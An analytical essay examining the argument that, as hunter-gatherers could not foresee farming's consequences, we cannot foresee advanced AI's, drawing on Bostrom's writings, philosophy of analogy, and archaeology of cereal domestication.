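# Bostrom's comparison of humanity before AI with hunter-gatherers before farming, and the argument from past ignorance of future technology

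## Where Bostrom makes the comparison, and what he uses it for

The historical-ignorance argument is that hunter-gatherers could not have anticipated what farming would do to human life, that we may be as badly placed to anticipate what advanced AI will do to ours, and that we should therefore be concerned about it. The argument draws on the work of the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has compared the beginning of farming with future technologies in several works since 2006. His purposes differ from one work to the next and seldom match this argument.

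Bostrom was the founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, from 2005 until it closed in 2024. According to the biography on his website, he has about 200 publications, including *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller on what might happen if machines became more intelligent than people. By superintelligence he means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all domains of interest, including scientific research and strategic planning.

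He also coined the term existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) counts a sufficiently horrible global tyranny as an existential disaster if nobody could ever overthrow it, even though the species would survive. A collapse of civilisation from which people later recovered would not count, however many it killed. In the Oxford Martin School's interview *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, he said that superintelligence would pose existential risks.

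A technological revolution is a dramatic change in how people live that a new technology brings about fairly quickly. LessWrong's *Technological revolution*, a reference entry on a web forum about rationality and AI, lists farming, movable type, the atomic bomb and the Internet as past examples, the same four that Bostrom had used.

### Farming as a test for the ethics of nanotechnology

The comparison and the argument come from Bostrom's *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* (2006), a short summary first published in the journal *Nanotechnology Perceptions*. The paper is about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, and does not mention AI.

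The précis opens with people taking up agriculture near Mesopotamia some eleven thousand years ago. Bostrom writes that population exploded while nutrition and quality of life got worse, at least at first, and that much later, denser populations greatly sped up cultural and technological change. His other examples also trace a technical step to its distant consequences. Gutenberg's press allowed Bibles to be mass-produced and helped fuel the Reformation and the scientific revolution; a few hundred years later, an improved version printed copies of *Mein Kampf*. Atomic physics led to the nuclear bomb. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 prompted the United States to set up a military research agency, whose communication network (designed, in Bostrom's telling, to survive a nuclear attack) later became the Internet. He adds that the long-term consequences of the Internet remain to be seen.

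Bostrom then asks what morality requires of someone who is involved in what may become a technological revolution, whether as an inventor, a regulator or just a voter, and who wants to act responsibly. He complains that applied ethics has a great deal on euthanasia and war and almost nothing on this question. By 2006 researchers were already trying to assess the ethical, legal and social implications of new technologies in advance. The main example was the Human Genome Project, and there was a push to do the same for nanotechnology. Bostrom suggests testing our moral principles and impact assessments on the past, by asking how they would have fared if someone had applied them in equivalent circumstances, just before the invention of farming or printing.

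The thought experiment tests the modern method of assessment. The précis does not address whether hunter-gatherers themselves could see ahead, or how well the modern method would have done. After the question, it suggests only that if we made such a comparison, we "might" become more modest about our ability to predict the long-term consequences of what we are about to do.

Bostrom thinks the farming example might lead us, "perhaps most importantly", to look harder at what later technologies a new technology would make possible. Farming illustrates this well, since on his account it sped up invention indirectly, by raising population density. He ranks this lesson above modesty, which comes first on his list and is the one people tend to take from the example. He also hopes we would notice effects that assessors tend to overlook, such as those on people's preferences or the balance of power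 between states. He thinks we might also grow humbler about whether any one person or group can steer events predictably for the better, and pay more attention to the institutions that gather information and decide on regulation and funding.

Bostrom's examples include harms such as worsening diets, *Mein Kampf* and the bomb, but he isn't calling for alarm. He uses them to advise on how to assess a technology, and the advice would apply equally to one that turned out very well.

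Bostrom treated the theme at greater length a year later, again in books about nanotechnology. *Technological revolutions: Ethics and policy in the dark* (Bostrom, 2007) names several difficulties in judging a technological revolution in its early stages. Its long-term impacts are unpredictable, the role of human agency in bringing it about is problematic, and such revolutions change culture, and "perhaps" human nature, along with the material conditions of life. *Technological revolutions and the problem of prediction*, from the same year, is another version of the essay.

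The difficulty about culture and human nature is as much about which standards to judge by as about predicting the future. Even a hunter-gatherer with an accurate description of city life would have had to judge it by her own preferences, and the people who would live in the city would have different ones.

LessWrong's entry, which relies on the 2007 essay, adds a point that weakens farming as a precedent. Past revolutions changed how people relate to the natural world, but some of the coming ones may directly alter memory, mood and mortality. If so, our descendants' preferences could differ from ours more than farmers' differed from foragers', and the history of farming would be a poor guide to the size of the change.

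### What people could foresee, and what we can

*The Future of Humanity* circulated as a draft in 2007, around the same time as the essays on policy in the dark. In it, Bostrom is much more confident about prediction than in those essays, and he does discuss what people in the past expected.

For this he relies on *Visions of the Future* by the economist Robert Heilbroner. Heilbroner argues that from the first humans until about the beginning of the eighteenth century, almost everyone who thought about the worldly future imagined it as materially unchanged. He says the papyri and cuneiform tablets of the early states record hopes of dynastic triumph and fears of ruin, but no thought that living conditions might change for the masses or even for the rulers. This evidence comes from literate societies that had long been farming, so applying it to foragers, who left no writing, is an extrapolation,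 though a natural one.

Bostrom gives a reason to expect the thesis to be true. For most of human history, technology developed too slowly for anyone to notice within a lifetime. Detecting the change would have required comparing levels of technology across long periods, and the methods for doing that, such as detailed historical accounts and excavations with carbon dating, are recent. Even someone who spotted a trend could not have told whether it was permanent or the rising half of a cycle. Cyclical views of history seemed natural to the ancient Maya and to many ancient Greeks.

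This explanation is plausible, but it attributes past ignorance to the lack of a record that we now have. Bostrom says that the long-run pattern of accumulating technology is "unmistakable" from our vantage point, and that since the Industrial Revolution perceptive people in developed countries have seen significant technological change within their own lives. The passage that best supports the claim about hunter-gatherers' ignorance therefore also gives a reason to think that we are better placed than they were to foresee future technology.

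Bostrom goes further in the same essay and argues that the distant future may be easier to predict than the near future. An hour after a traveller sets out, it may be very hard to say where she is, yet quite safe to say that she will have reached her destination after five hours. Bostrom thinks predictability comes in degrees. Being able to rule out a single scenario is already a little of it, and he places us somewhere in the middle of the wide range between having no clue and knowing exactly what will happen. He rejects the argument Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz made in a paper on nanotechnology, that preparing for the future does not require accurate prediction, only things like resilient institutions and a capacity to learn from experience. He replies that learning from experience is useless unless we can predict that the lessons of the past will still apply.

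Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is that humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. He compares this to pouring sand into a large box. How one pours affects where the sand lands first, but the box fills up if the pouring continues. Similarly, research funding may decide which capabilities arrive early, but on this conjecture it does not decide which ones eventually arrive.

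Bostrom accepts that the conjecture could be false. Some physically possible capability might be too difficult to reach with any amount of effort, or might be reachable only through a technology that people could have developed but never did. He also allows that someone might accept the conjecture and still expect research to stop before every possible capability is reached.

If the conjecture holds, we can foresee some capabilities without knowing who will build them or when. To do this, Bostrom uses what the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler called theoretical applied science, which means working out from established physics or computer simulation what systems that nobody can yet build would be able to do. This method does not predict how a capability will be used or what effects it will have. Those depend on the order in which technologies arrive, laws and customs, individual choices,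 and luck, which Bostrom says are often hard to predict.

The two halves of his view are compatible because the farming example is about effects and the conjecture is about capabilities. A forager who somehow believed the conjecture might have guessed that people would one day control how their food plants reproduce. But she could not have inferred from this when it would happen, or that worse diets and kings would follow.

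The essay comes closest to arguing from past ignorance to present danger when it discusses existential risks themselves. Bostrom notes that scholars conceived of many of the existential risks that now seem most significant only in recent decades, so there are probably others that nobody has thought of yet. This is a firmer induction than any from the Stone Age, because the gap in foresight is only decades long and we can check who thought of what and when. But it is a reason to worry about unknown risks, and superintelligence was already a known one.

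In a shorter chapter, also from 2009 and also called *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom places farming and superintelligence in the same series of changes. He writes that language, agriculture and perhaps the Industrial Revolution fundamentally changed the human condition, and asks which foreseeable developments would change it at least as much. He rejects the answer "none" because it would mean that human life has just now reached its final form, at a time when things seem to be changing faster than ever. He expects large effects from virtual reality, surveillance and nanotechnology, among others, and though he finds these effects hard to predict, he writes that it "seems a safe bet" that there will be some. He adds that superintelligence would probably follow swiftly once machines matched the human mind in general reasoning, and that its creation would be the most momentous event in the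 history of the species. He asks readers who doubt all this whether they think such technologies are impossible or merely slow to come.

This chapter contains all the premises of the argument from past ignorance, but Bostrom uses them for the opposite purpose. He asks what we can foresee, and superintelligence is one of his answers.

### Growth rates, and the case for taking AI seriously

Bostrom also discusses farming in the first chapter of *Superintelligence*, as an episode in economic growth. He writes that in early prehistory, human productive capacity took on the order of a million years to grow enough to feed one million more people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC, after the spread of farming, the same amount of growth took two centuries. The modern world economy grows by that amount every ninety minutes on average.

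Bostrom takes his doubling times from the economist Robin Hanson, who used historical data on the economy and population to estimate how long the world economy took to double under each way of life: 224,000 years for hunter-gatherers, 909 years for farming societies and 6.3 years for industrial society. (In Hanson's model, the present world is still a mixture of farming and industry, and grows more slowly than the 6.3-year figure implies.) The move to farming shortened the doubling time by a factor of about 246, and the move to industry by a factor of about 144. Another speed-up of that size would cut the doubling time from 6.3 years, or roughly 2,300 days, to between nine and sixteen days. Bostrom gives the result as about two weeks.

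Bostrom grants that such a rate seems fantastic, but he remarks that observers in earlier epochs might have found it equally preposterous that the world economy would one day double several times within a single lifespan. Of everything he has published on AI, this remark comes closest to the hunter-gatherer comparison. He uses it only to answer readers who want to reject rapid growth because it sounds absurd, by pointing out that the present would have sounded absurd too. That is a fair reply to incredulity, but it gives no reason to expect another jump in the growth rate or to think that such a jump would be dangerous.

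Bostrom says at the start of the chapter that he does not place much weight on the pattern, and two ratios are very little to extrapolate from. A few pages later he writes that the case for taking a machine intelligence revolution seriously "need not rely on curve-fitting exercises", because there are stronger reasons, which concern what a superintelligence would be. The best known is the intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that if designing machines is an intellectual task, then a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task can design still better machines, and so on. Bostrom (2006), in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, had also called superintelligence the most important invention ever made and denied that it would be "just another technological development", so farming is of little use to him as a precedent.

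No dated statement has turned up in which Bostrom compares humanity before AI with hunter-gatherers before farming. The AI version of the argument is a reconstruction that combines a lesson he drew about nanotechnology with a claim about AI's dangers that he supports on other grounds, so its faults are not necessarily his.

Bostrom has other images for our position with regard to AI, which are easily confused with the hunter-gatherer comparison. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of him, mentions that he sometimes compares people with gorillas, since one primate dominates the planet and the other is close to annihilation. That comparison is about power, because foreseeing the rise of humans would have done little to help the gorillas. The profile also quotes his line that before an intelligence explosion we are like "small children playing with a bomb". This image involves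 some ignorance, since he adds that we have little idea when the detonation will occur, but there is no mystery about what a bomb does, and the children's problem is that they are too immature to be holding it.

Bostrom's comparison of us to ants is the closest in spirit to the farming example. On his website, as of August 2026, he writes that we are "fairly profoundly in the dark" about how our present choices affect long-term outcomes, like ants who carry needles from one place to another with little idea why they do it or whether it is good. He worries that a single consideration we have missed could make well-meant work harmful. The comparison doesn't involve an earlier technology, and the ignorance it describes applies to attempts to make AI safe as well as attempts to build it.

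## The argument, premise by premise

Since the AI version of the argument is a reconstruction, there is some freedom in how to word it. A version that tries to be fair to the people who find it persuasive has six steps:

1. People before earlier technological revolutions, above all hunter-gatherers before farming, could not anticipate them (the historical premise).
2. We stand towards coming technologies as those people stood towards theirs (the similarity premise).
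3. So we probably cannot anticipate the next technological revolution (the interim conclusion).
4. When a technology may have vast effects that we cannot foresee, we ought to worry and prepare (the concern premise).
5. Advanced AI is a technology of this kind (the AI premise).
6. So we ought to be concerned about advanced AI.

The last step is deductive, so anyone who accepts the concern premise and the AI premise has to accept the conclusion, even without the history of hunter-gatherers. That history matters only because it supports part of the AI premise, which is that AI's effects may be vast and that we cannot foresee them. Past ignorance of future technology is evidence that we cannot foresee AI's effects, but not that they may be vast. It therefore gives a reader who expects AI to be a minor technology no reason to change her mind.

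The other steps need different kinds of support. The historical premise is an inductive generalisation from a few cases, and archaeologists and historians can check it. It goes further than the usual evidence, because the ancient tablets that Heilbroner discusses show only what people did not write down, and even if people did not anticipate later changes, they might have been able to. The similarity premise is an analogy. The concern premise is a value judgement, since two people could agree on every fact about farming and AI and still disagree about how much our ignorance should worry us.

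Aristotle described two ways to reason from past cases to a new one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). An argument from example draws a general rule from past cases and then applies it. In Aristotle's illustration, the Thebans' war against their neighbours the Phocians was an evil, so war against neighbours is an evil, so it would be an evil for the Athenians to fight their neighbours the Thebans. An argument from likeness goes straight from one case to a similar one. The historical-ignorance argument could use either form to get from the foragers to us. If it relies on a rule that nobody ever anticipates a technological revolution, a single well-anticipated revolution refutes it. A counterexample does less damage if the argument relies on likeness, but the argument then depends on how much we resemble the foragers. The six steps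 above follow the likeness version, which is easier to defend.

### Four kinds of ignorance

The word "anticipate" is vague. A person can fail to know that a technology is possible, when it will come, what it will do, or whether that will be good, and knowing one of these doesn't require knowing the rest. For example, *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that in 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge claimed to be surer that technology would transform humanity beyond recognition than of how it would happen, a process he said "cannot yet be predicted". In Bostrom's image of children with a bomb, quoted in The New Yorker, the children mainly don't know when it will go off.

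The table below imagines an observer shortly before each of four revolutions. The entries for farming simply assume that the historical premise is true.

| Observer | Is it possible? | When will it come? | What will it do? | Will that be good? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A forager before farming | Has never thought of it | No idea | No idea | Cannot ask |
| A scribe in the 1440s | Could easily grasp the idea | No idea | More books; the Reformation is out of sight | Hard to say |
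| A physicist on the Manhattan Project | Thinks so | Perhaps within the war | A huge explosion; the later politics are unclear | Depends on who gets it first |
| Us, before superintelligence | Many experts think so, some philosophers deny it | Estimates differ by decades | Many suggestions, little agreement | Experts disagree |

For printing and nuclear energy, the entries are inferences from what the technologies were for, because *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions*, which supplies both examples, does not cover what people at the time expected. Anyone who had watched a scribe at work could have understood the point of a machine that copied books faster. The builders of the nuclear bomb were racing to get it before Hitler did, so they must have thought it could be built and had some idea of what it was for. They could hardly have foreseen the indirect effects, though. On Bostrom's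 account, fear of a nuclear attack shaped the network that became the Internet.

The AI entries come from people who thought about AI in advance, some of them decades ago. The AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) traces the idea of superintelligence back at least to Good in 1965 and Alan Turing in 1951. Turing warned that a thinking machine might think better than we do, and called this a "new danger". So we differ most from the foragers on the question of possibility, although the philosopher John Searle and others have argued that machines cannot have genuine intelligence.

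We know less about timing. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom concluded from surveys of experts that machines would probably reach human-level intelligence by the middle of this century, and perhaps considerably sooner. Fisher and Severini object that people who answer such surveys are likely to take the idea of these machines seriously already. They add that only 31 per cent of those asked replied to the more recent survey, and that about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters ran.

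People have suggested many possible effects of AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, lists new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that depend on AI, races to grab resources in space, and digital beings whose interests might matter morally. It also lists opportunities to dramatically improve people's lives and collective decisions. This is much more than the foragers had, but people can list many possible effects and still have little idea which will occur.

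Experts are also divided on whether the result will be good, and more technical knowledge might not settle the matter. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped pioneer the methods behind current AI, has attributed the disagreement between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed". The investor Marc Andreessen regards the pessimists as either naive or self-interested.

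### Naming AI while denying foresight

The interim conclusion is that we probably cannot anticipate the next technological revolution, yet the AI premise is that it may well be AI. Taken literally, the interim conclusion even counts against AI, because a revolution that we cannot anticipate is unlikely to come from a technology that has already been the subject of a bestseller.

The obvious repair is to claim ignorance only about a technology's effects. The interim conclusion then becomes that even when we can see a technological revolution coming, we probably cannot foresee what it will do. People can still name AI as a coming revolution under this claim, which also fits Bostrom's view in the longer version of *The Future of Humanity* that new capabilities are easier to foresee than their uses.

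But this repair makes the hunter-gatherers less like us, because they supposedly had no idea of farming, whereas we have been arguing about advanced AI for decades. It therefore matters why they could not foresee farming's effects. If the reason was that they had no concept of farming, their ignorance is little evidence of ours, since nobody can work out the consequences of something they have never thought of. But if the reason was that a technology's effects depend on a long series of choices by people not yet born, which nobody can predict however well they understand the technology, then it applies to us as well.

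We can't use farming to determine which explanation is right, because the foragers had both problems. Printing and nuclear energy are more informative, since people who understood the device still seem to have missed many of its indirect effects. An advocate of the repaired argument would therefore do better to start with printing. But the argument would then be much less dramatic, because it would show only a partial failure of foresight by people who knew what they were building.

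Another difficulty is that the concern premise applies only if we can say that the effects of AI may be vast, and we couldn't say that if we knew nothing about them. The argument therefore requires us to know that the effects could be enormous without knowing what they will be. Bostrom's "safe bet" in the shorter 2009 chapter is a position of this kind. It is coherent, but it needs a reason to think the effects could be enormous, and the comparison with foragers doesn't provide one.

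Fisher and Severini set out what such a reason would involve. They argue that the question of whether AI will transform society comes before the question of whether the transformation will be good, and that answering it requires a view on three others: whether intelligence outside biology is possible, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether innovation will keep speeding up. On the third, they compare the growth of innovations with the growth of bottlenecks, the problems that hold innovation back. If innovations grow faster, each makes the next one easier and technology accelerates. If both grow at the same rate, progress is roughly steady, and if bottlenecks grow faster, it stalls.

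They think being certain that AI will transform society would take something like faith in technology. Most of this criticism doesn't apply to the AI premise, which claims only that the effects *may* be vast. That claim holds if superintelligence might be feasible and technology might keep advancing long enough to reach it.

The tension also goes away if the revolution we cannot anticipate is whatever comes after AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes AI that speeds up research so much that a century of technological progress takes only a few years. In that case, we might have foreseen the AI but have no idea what it would invent. This version is closer to Bostrom's own use of farming, since the lesson he ranked highest was to look at the later technologies that a new one makes possible. However, it depends on the substantial prediction that AI will be able to do a great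 deal of research.

### How good the analogy is

In an argument by analogy, we infer from the known similarities between two things that a further feature of one probably belongs to the other. Here the two things are people before farming and people before advanced AI, and the further feature is being unable to anticipate what is coming. According to common guidelines given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, similarities relevant to the conclusion strengthen such an argument, relevant differences weaken it, and several analogous cases support it better than one.

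Relevance is the hardest of these to judge. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as" and "is congruent with" have the same logical properties, so there is a formal analogy between swans and line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but nobody would conclude from this that congruent lines do too. Similarly, it would be irrelevant that farming and AI both save labour, or that both began in a few places, unless these similarities had something to do with whether people could foresee the consequences.

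Competition does seem to be a relevant similarity between farming and AI. Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that competitive pressures led to agriculture without anyone choosing it. Vinge expected competition to drive the development of superintelligent machines too, because the advantage of being first would be so great. Knowing people's plans doesn't help much to predict an outcome that competition produces and nobody intended, and this was presumably as true for the foragers as it is for us.

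The differences are at least as relevant as the similarities. Technological change was too slow for the foragers to notice, as Bostrom explains, but we notice it all the time. We can also learn from AI as it develops. By the estimates Bostrom cites in *Superintelligence*, the world economy grew so slowly, even after farming had spread, that the first farmers were long dead before most of the consequences of farming arrived. The developers of AI will probably live to see many of the consequences of their work and may be able to correct some mistakes, although a very fast change would leave them little time.

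Printing is in some ways a closer match for AI. It too was a deliberate invention with an obvious immediate use, and it indirectly affected religion and science. But a press only copies what people have written, whereas AI could be so important because it might do the thinking itself. The atomic bomb's origins are an even closer match, since scientists raced to build it knowing that it was dangerous. However, the bomb had one main function, which physicists could work out beforehand, while AI has many.

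Across the three cases, the more the people involved resembled us, the better they could foresee the direct effects of what they were making. They seem to have missed the indirect effects each time. Three cases can't establish a pattern, but they support the version of the argument that limits our ignorance to effects, and they suggest limiting it further to indirect effects.

It is also hard to find many more cases. *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* includes one other example, the Internet, and Bostrom mentions language and industry alongside farming in the shorter 2009 chapter, which brings the total to six. These cases are not all independent, since on Bostrom's account printing contributed to the scientific revolution, without which there would have been no atomic physics.

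A worse problem is that people pick the cases on the lists in hindsight, because their consequences were enormous and surprising. To find out how often foresight fails, we would need a fairer reference class (the set of past cases used to judge a new one). It would also have to include technologies whose effects people predicted correctly, and technologies that people expected to be revolutionary but that had little effect.

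The philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed a stricter test. She held that the feature we carry over from one case to the other must have a causal connection with the features they share. For a general claim that AI belongs in the same series as farming and industry, this is hard to satisfy. The *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a set of online notes to the book, comments that there is no good explanation of what was so special about the two periods in which growth sped up. Historians have suggested many causes of the Industrial Revolution, but none that clearly occurred on just those two occasions. Without a cause, we can't check whether AI has it. (The entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia* considers Hesse's condition too strict, since a strong correlation can support an analogy when nobody knows the cause. Two cases are not a strong correlation.)

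Another of the usual guidelines is that an analogy is weaker the less we know about the things compared. This is a problem for the argument, because its interim conclusion is that we know very little about AI. An advocate who stresses this ignorance has less reason to say that AI is like farming.

Whether this defeats the argument depends on how much she is trying to prove. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. John Stuart Mill dismissed this kind of argument because we knew so little about other properties that might matter. Susan Stebbing found Reid's argument "not unplausible" because he had claimed so little.

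### Three conclusions of different strength

The hunter-gatherer argument does establish its weakest conclusion, that being unable to imagine a technology is no reason to dismiss it. If foragers could not imagine cities and empires, then some things that people cannot imagine do happen. One case is enough to show this, so we need not resemble the foragers closely. The result is still very modest. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, calling an idea plausible usually means that it deserves more attention than ideas that are merely possible. The foragers' failure of imagination removes one bad reason for ignoring AI, but it doesn't show that AI deserves more attention than other possibilities.

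A stronger conclusion is that our estimates of AI's effects should be wide. Suppose a forecaster is confident that AI will add between one and two percentage points to annual economic growth. The history of printing and the bomb gives her some reason to be less confident, because people who understood a technology have often missed what followed from it. But the examples don't show how much wider her range should be, and they apply better to distant, indirect effects than to what AI will do next year. She should still make an estimate because, as Bostrom points out, any meaningful decision relies on some prediction.

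A wider estimate includes better outcomes as well as worse ones. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population would always outgrow the food supply and keep most people poor. In the shorter 2009 chapter, Bostrom explains that this prediction failed because the economy grew faster, and population more slowly, than Malthus expected. He attributes long-run economic growth to technology. Malthus did not foresee the technological revolution that was already beginning around him, and its effects were mostly good.

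The strongest conclusion is that AI in particular is dangerous, and the premises do not establish it. If we can't foresee the effects of AI, we can't foresee that they will be harmful. An advocate could reply that a wide enough range of outcomes will include some terrible ones. Together with the concern premise, this might justify preparing for them, but it would show only that AI *could* be dangerous, and the same range would include some wonderful outcomes.

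In the same chapter, Bostrom bases his own case for danger on humanity's record of survival. He observes that we have survived volcanoes, meteor impacts and other natural hazards for tens of thousands of years, so these are unlikely to wipe us out soon, but that we have no such record with the hazards we are now creating. This is a better historical argument than the one about foragers, because it gives a reason to worry more about new technologies than about natural hazards. But his new hazards also include nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and high-energy particle colliders, so showing that AI belongs near the top of the list would require evidence about AI itself, such as whether its developers can control what it does.

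## What hunter-gatherers could have known about farming

The historical premise that hunter-gatherers could not have anticipated farming covers both the technique and its consequences. Foragers may well have been able to think of keeping some seed, sowing it and coming back for the harvest. The consequences would have been much harder to foresee. Archaeologists can show in some detail what foragers did with plants, but they have to guess from this what foragers expected.

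### From wild grain to crops

In southwest Asia, people gathered wild wheat and barley, later began to cultivate the wild plants, and eventually had domesticated ones. Cultivation means tending plants, for example by sowing or protecting them, while domestication is a change in the plants themselves. A ripe ear of wild wheat shatters, or breaks apart, and drops its grain on the ground, but a domesticated ear stays whole until someone threshes it.

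A plant that doesn't shatter does badly in the wild, because its seeds don't disperse. But if people harvest ripe ears and sow part of what they bring home, the plants that kept their grain supply more than their share of next year's seed. Over enough harvests, this can domesticate a crop without anyone intending it. Some crops began as weeds in fields of other crops, as *Commensal domestication pathways amongst plants* describes for rye in Europe and kodo millet in India.

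Archaeologists can trace the domestication of cereals because shattering leaves a smooth scar on the ear, while threshing leaves a rough one. *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication* (Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues, 2026) examines plant remains from Sharara and el-Hemmeh, two early settlements 25 kilometres apart in southern Jordan. Between about 9400 and 8700 BC, the barley and wheat that people ate at both sites were still wild. By 7500 to 7000 BC, the cereals at el-Hemmeh were domesticated. The earlier samples contain weeds that grow in ground that isn't tilled every year, so Whitlam and colleagues suggest that early cultivation may have meant keeping grazing animals off a stand of wild cereals and resowing it from time to time.

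Most researchers think domestication was slow. *Between domestication and civilization* estimates that it took 2,000 to 3,000 years in both western Asia, where it ended around 7500 to 7000 BC, and China, where it ended around 4500 to 4000 BC. *On the Origins and Dissemination of Domesticated Sorghum and Pearl Millet* gives 3,000 to 4,000 years for wheat and barley. If the share of plants that kept their grain had risen steadily from 10 to 90 per cent over 2,500 years, it would have risen by less than one percentage point per human generation, which is too little for anyone to notice.

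Peleg, Abbo and Gopher (2022), in *When half is more than the whole*, argue instead that people domesticated wheat quickly and on purpose. Wheat has two copies of the gene that controls shattering, and if a mutation disables only one of them, the top of the ear shatters while the bottom holds. A single ear can then leave both smooth and rough scars, so the proportion of rough scars is a poor measure of how far domestication had gone. Peleg and colleagues add that foragers could have noticed these half-shattering ears in the wild and seen how useful they were. They also cite an earlier estimate that people could have domesticated einkorn, another kind of wheat, within 20 to 200 years.

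That estimate is of how fast domestication could have happened, and the actual pace may have been slower. The objection about scars is also weaker for barley, because a single mutation can stop the whole ear from shattering. The evidence still favors the slow account, though the record for wheat is less clear than it once seemed.

### A possible trial 23,000 years ago

The oldest proposed evidence of cultivation predates farming by some 11,000 years. About 23,000 years ago, foragers lived all year round at Ohalo II, a camp of brush huts on the shore of the Sea of Galilee. Soon after they left, the lake rose and covered the site, preserving about 150,000 charred seeds and fruits. Snir, Nadel and colleagues (2015) report in *The Origin of Cultivation and Proto-Weeds, Long Before Neolithic Farming* that people there gathered more than 140 species, including wild wheat, barley and oats. The foragers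 ground grain on a stone slab and cut cereals with flint blades set in handles.

Snir and colleagues think that the camp's inhabitants also sowed small plots. About a tenth of the seeds come from 13 species that are weeds today. Of the scars, 36 per cent of those on barley and 25 per cent of those on wheat are rough, and archaeologists usually treat anything above 10 per cent as a sign of domestication. Snir and colleagues do not claim that the plants were domesticated, and they have no evidence that anyone continued the experiment after the camp was abandoned.

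The evidence from weeds is disputed. Weide, Hodgson and Leschner surveyed modern vegetation in the same region and found that the plants archaeologists usually count as field weeds also grow in wild grassland. Their main objection is that archaeologists often identify only a plant's genus, which can include both field weeds and wild plants. This objection applies less to Ohalo II, where the seeds are so well preserved that Snir and colleagues could often identify the species. The most common weed there, corn cleavers, now rarely grows outside fields in the region.

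The scars can also be explained in more than one way. The objection from half-shattering ears applies to those on the wheat. For the barley, researchers at el-Hemmeh had earlier suggested that rough scars at their site came from ears harvested green. Snir and colleagues reject this explanation for Ohalo II because green ears break cleanly once they have dried. Cultivation at the camp is a reasonable but unproven hypothesis.

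Even if the foragers at Ohalo II only gathered their grain, they could probably have sown it. People who carried cereals home every year must have spilled some and seen it sprout. Ramsey (2023) reviewed plant remains from 19 sites in the region, dating from the 13,500 years before farming, and suggests that marshes served as a "domestication laboratory", where generations of foragers learned how plants respond to human use. This too is a hypothesis, but it doesn't depend on the disputed weeds.

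The number of separate peoples who took up farming is stronger evidence that foragers could have thought of it. *Let's go fishing*, a study of how small-scale societies get their food, reports that researchers have identified at least eleven regions where people domesticated plants or animals independently. In the lower Yangtze valley, for instance, *Rice Domestication Revealed by Reduced Shattering of Archaeological rice* reports that rice that kept its grain when ripe was dominant by 7,000 years ago.

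Foragers lived for a very long time without farming, perhaps because conditions were worse for growing cereals. The first domesticated species appear in different regions at around the same time, near the end of the last ice age. Whitlam and colleagues mention that rainfall, groundwater and carbon dioxide may all have increased then, which would have helped cereals to grow. So earlier foragers may have understood sowing and found that it wasn't worth the trouble.

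### What a person at each stage could see

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, the historian Ian Morris imagines telling an ice-age hunter-gatherer that the world economy will become thirty times bigger. Morris thinks she could easily understand the number, but not what the growth would involve: permanent villages, new diseases, long days in the fields, chiefs and eventually kings. This is only a thought experiment, but we can use archaeology to be more specific about what people could see.

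A gatherer at Ohalo II could see where wild barley grew well. A villager at el-Hemmeh around 9000 BC could probably compare a stand that she had protected with one that she hadn't. She might also have noticed that barley from wetter ground tended to have larger grains. Whitlam and colleagues found this pattern in the grains they analysed, though it was weak. People whose food depended on watching plants were well placed to learn these short-term effects of cultivation.

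Population growth would have been harder to foresee. Settled women tend to have children closer together, as *The Elevated Susceptibility to Diabetes in India* explains, and a villager might have noticed that. But to foresee the eventual growth, she would have had to project a small increase over dozens of generations. Hanson estimates that even the economies of farming societies took about nine centuries to double.

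Cities and writing appeared in Mesopotamia in the fourth millennium BC, more than three thousand years after cereals were fully domesticated, and other developments had to happen first. *Between domestication and civilization* proposes that growing fruit trees contributed to the rise of cities in both western Asia and China. Even a thorough knowledge of barley would not have let anyone predict this.

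It is also unclear when anyone could have foreseen farming. *Harvesting cereals at Tappeh Sang-e Chakhmaq and the introduction of farming* dates the change from foraging to farming in southwest Asia to between about 13,000 and 7000 BC. Weide, Riehl and colleagues (2018) report in *A systematic review of wild grass exploitation* that people at Chogha Golan in western Iran gathered wild grasses for almost 2,000 years before domesticated wheat replaced them. If farming developed this slowly, there was no last generation before it that could have discussed whether to begin. People decided whether to protect a stand of grass or save a basket of seed, and each decision changed very little.

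If Peleg and colleagues are right, there may have been such a moment after all, at least for wheat. But the people involved would then have recognised useful plants and cultivated them deliberately, so they would have known about the technique. Both accounts count against the claim that foragers could not have thought of farming, but neither gives any reason to think that they could have foreseen cities, states or writing.

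The claim about distant effects still holds for early cultivators, who knew how to farm but could not foresee farming's distant effects. This version is more useful to the argument than the original because we already have a concept of AI, which makes early cultivators a better comparison for us than foragers who had never thought of farming.

### The health of early farmers

Worse health is the best-known harm of farming, and unlike cities, it began to appear early. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* traces the finding to work in the 1980s, which associated the change to farming with shorter adults and more signs of bone disease. Later research mostly agrees. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic review that found declining height in 14 analyses of populations from several continents, but it notes places where height stayed the same or rose. The usual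 explanations are a narrower diet, a greater risk of famine and, in permanent settlements, more infectious disease.

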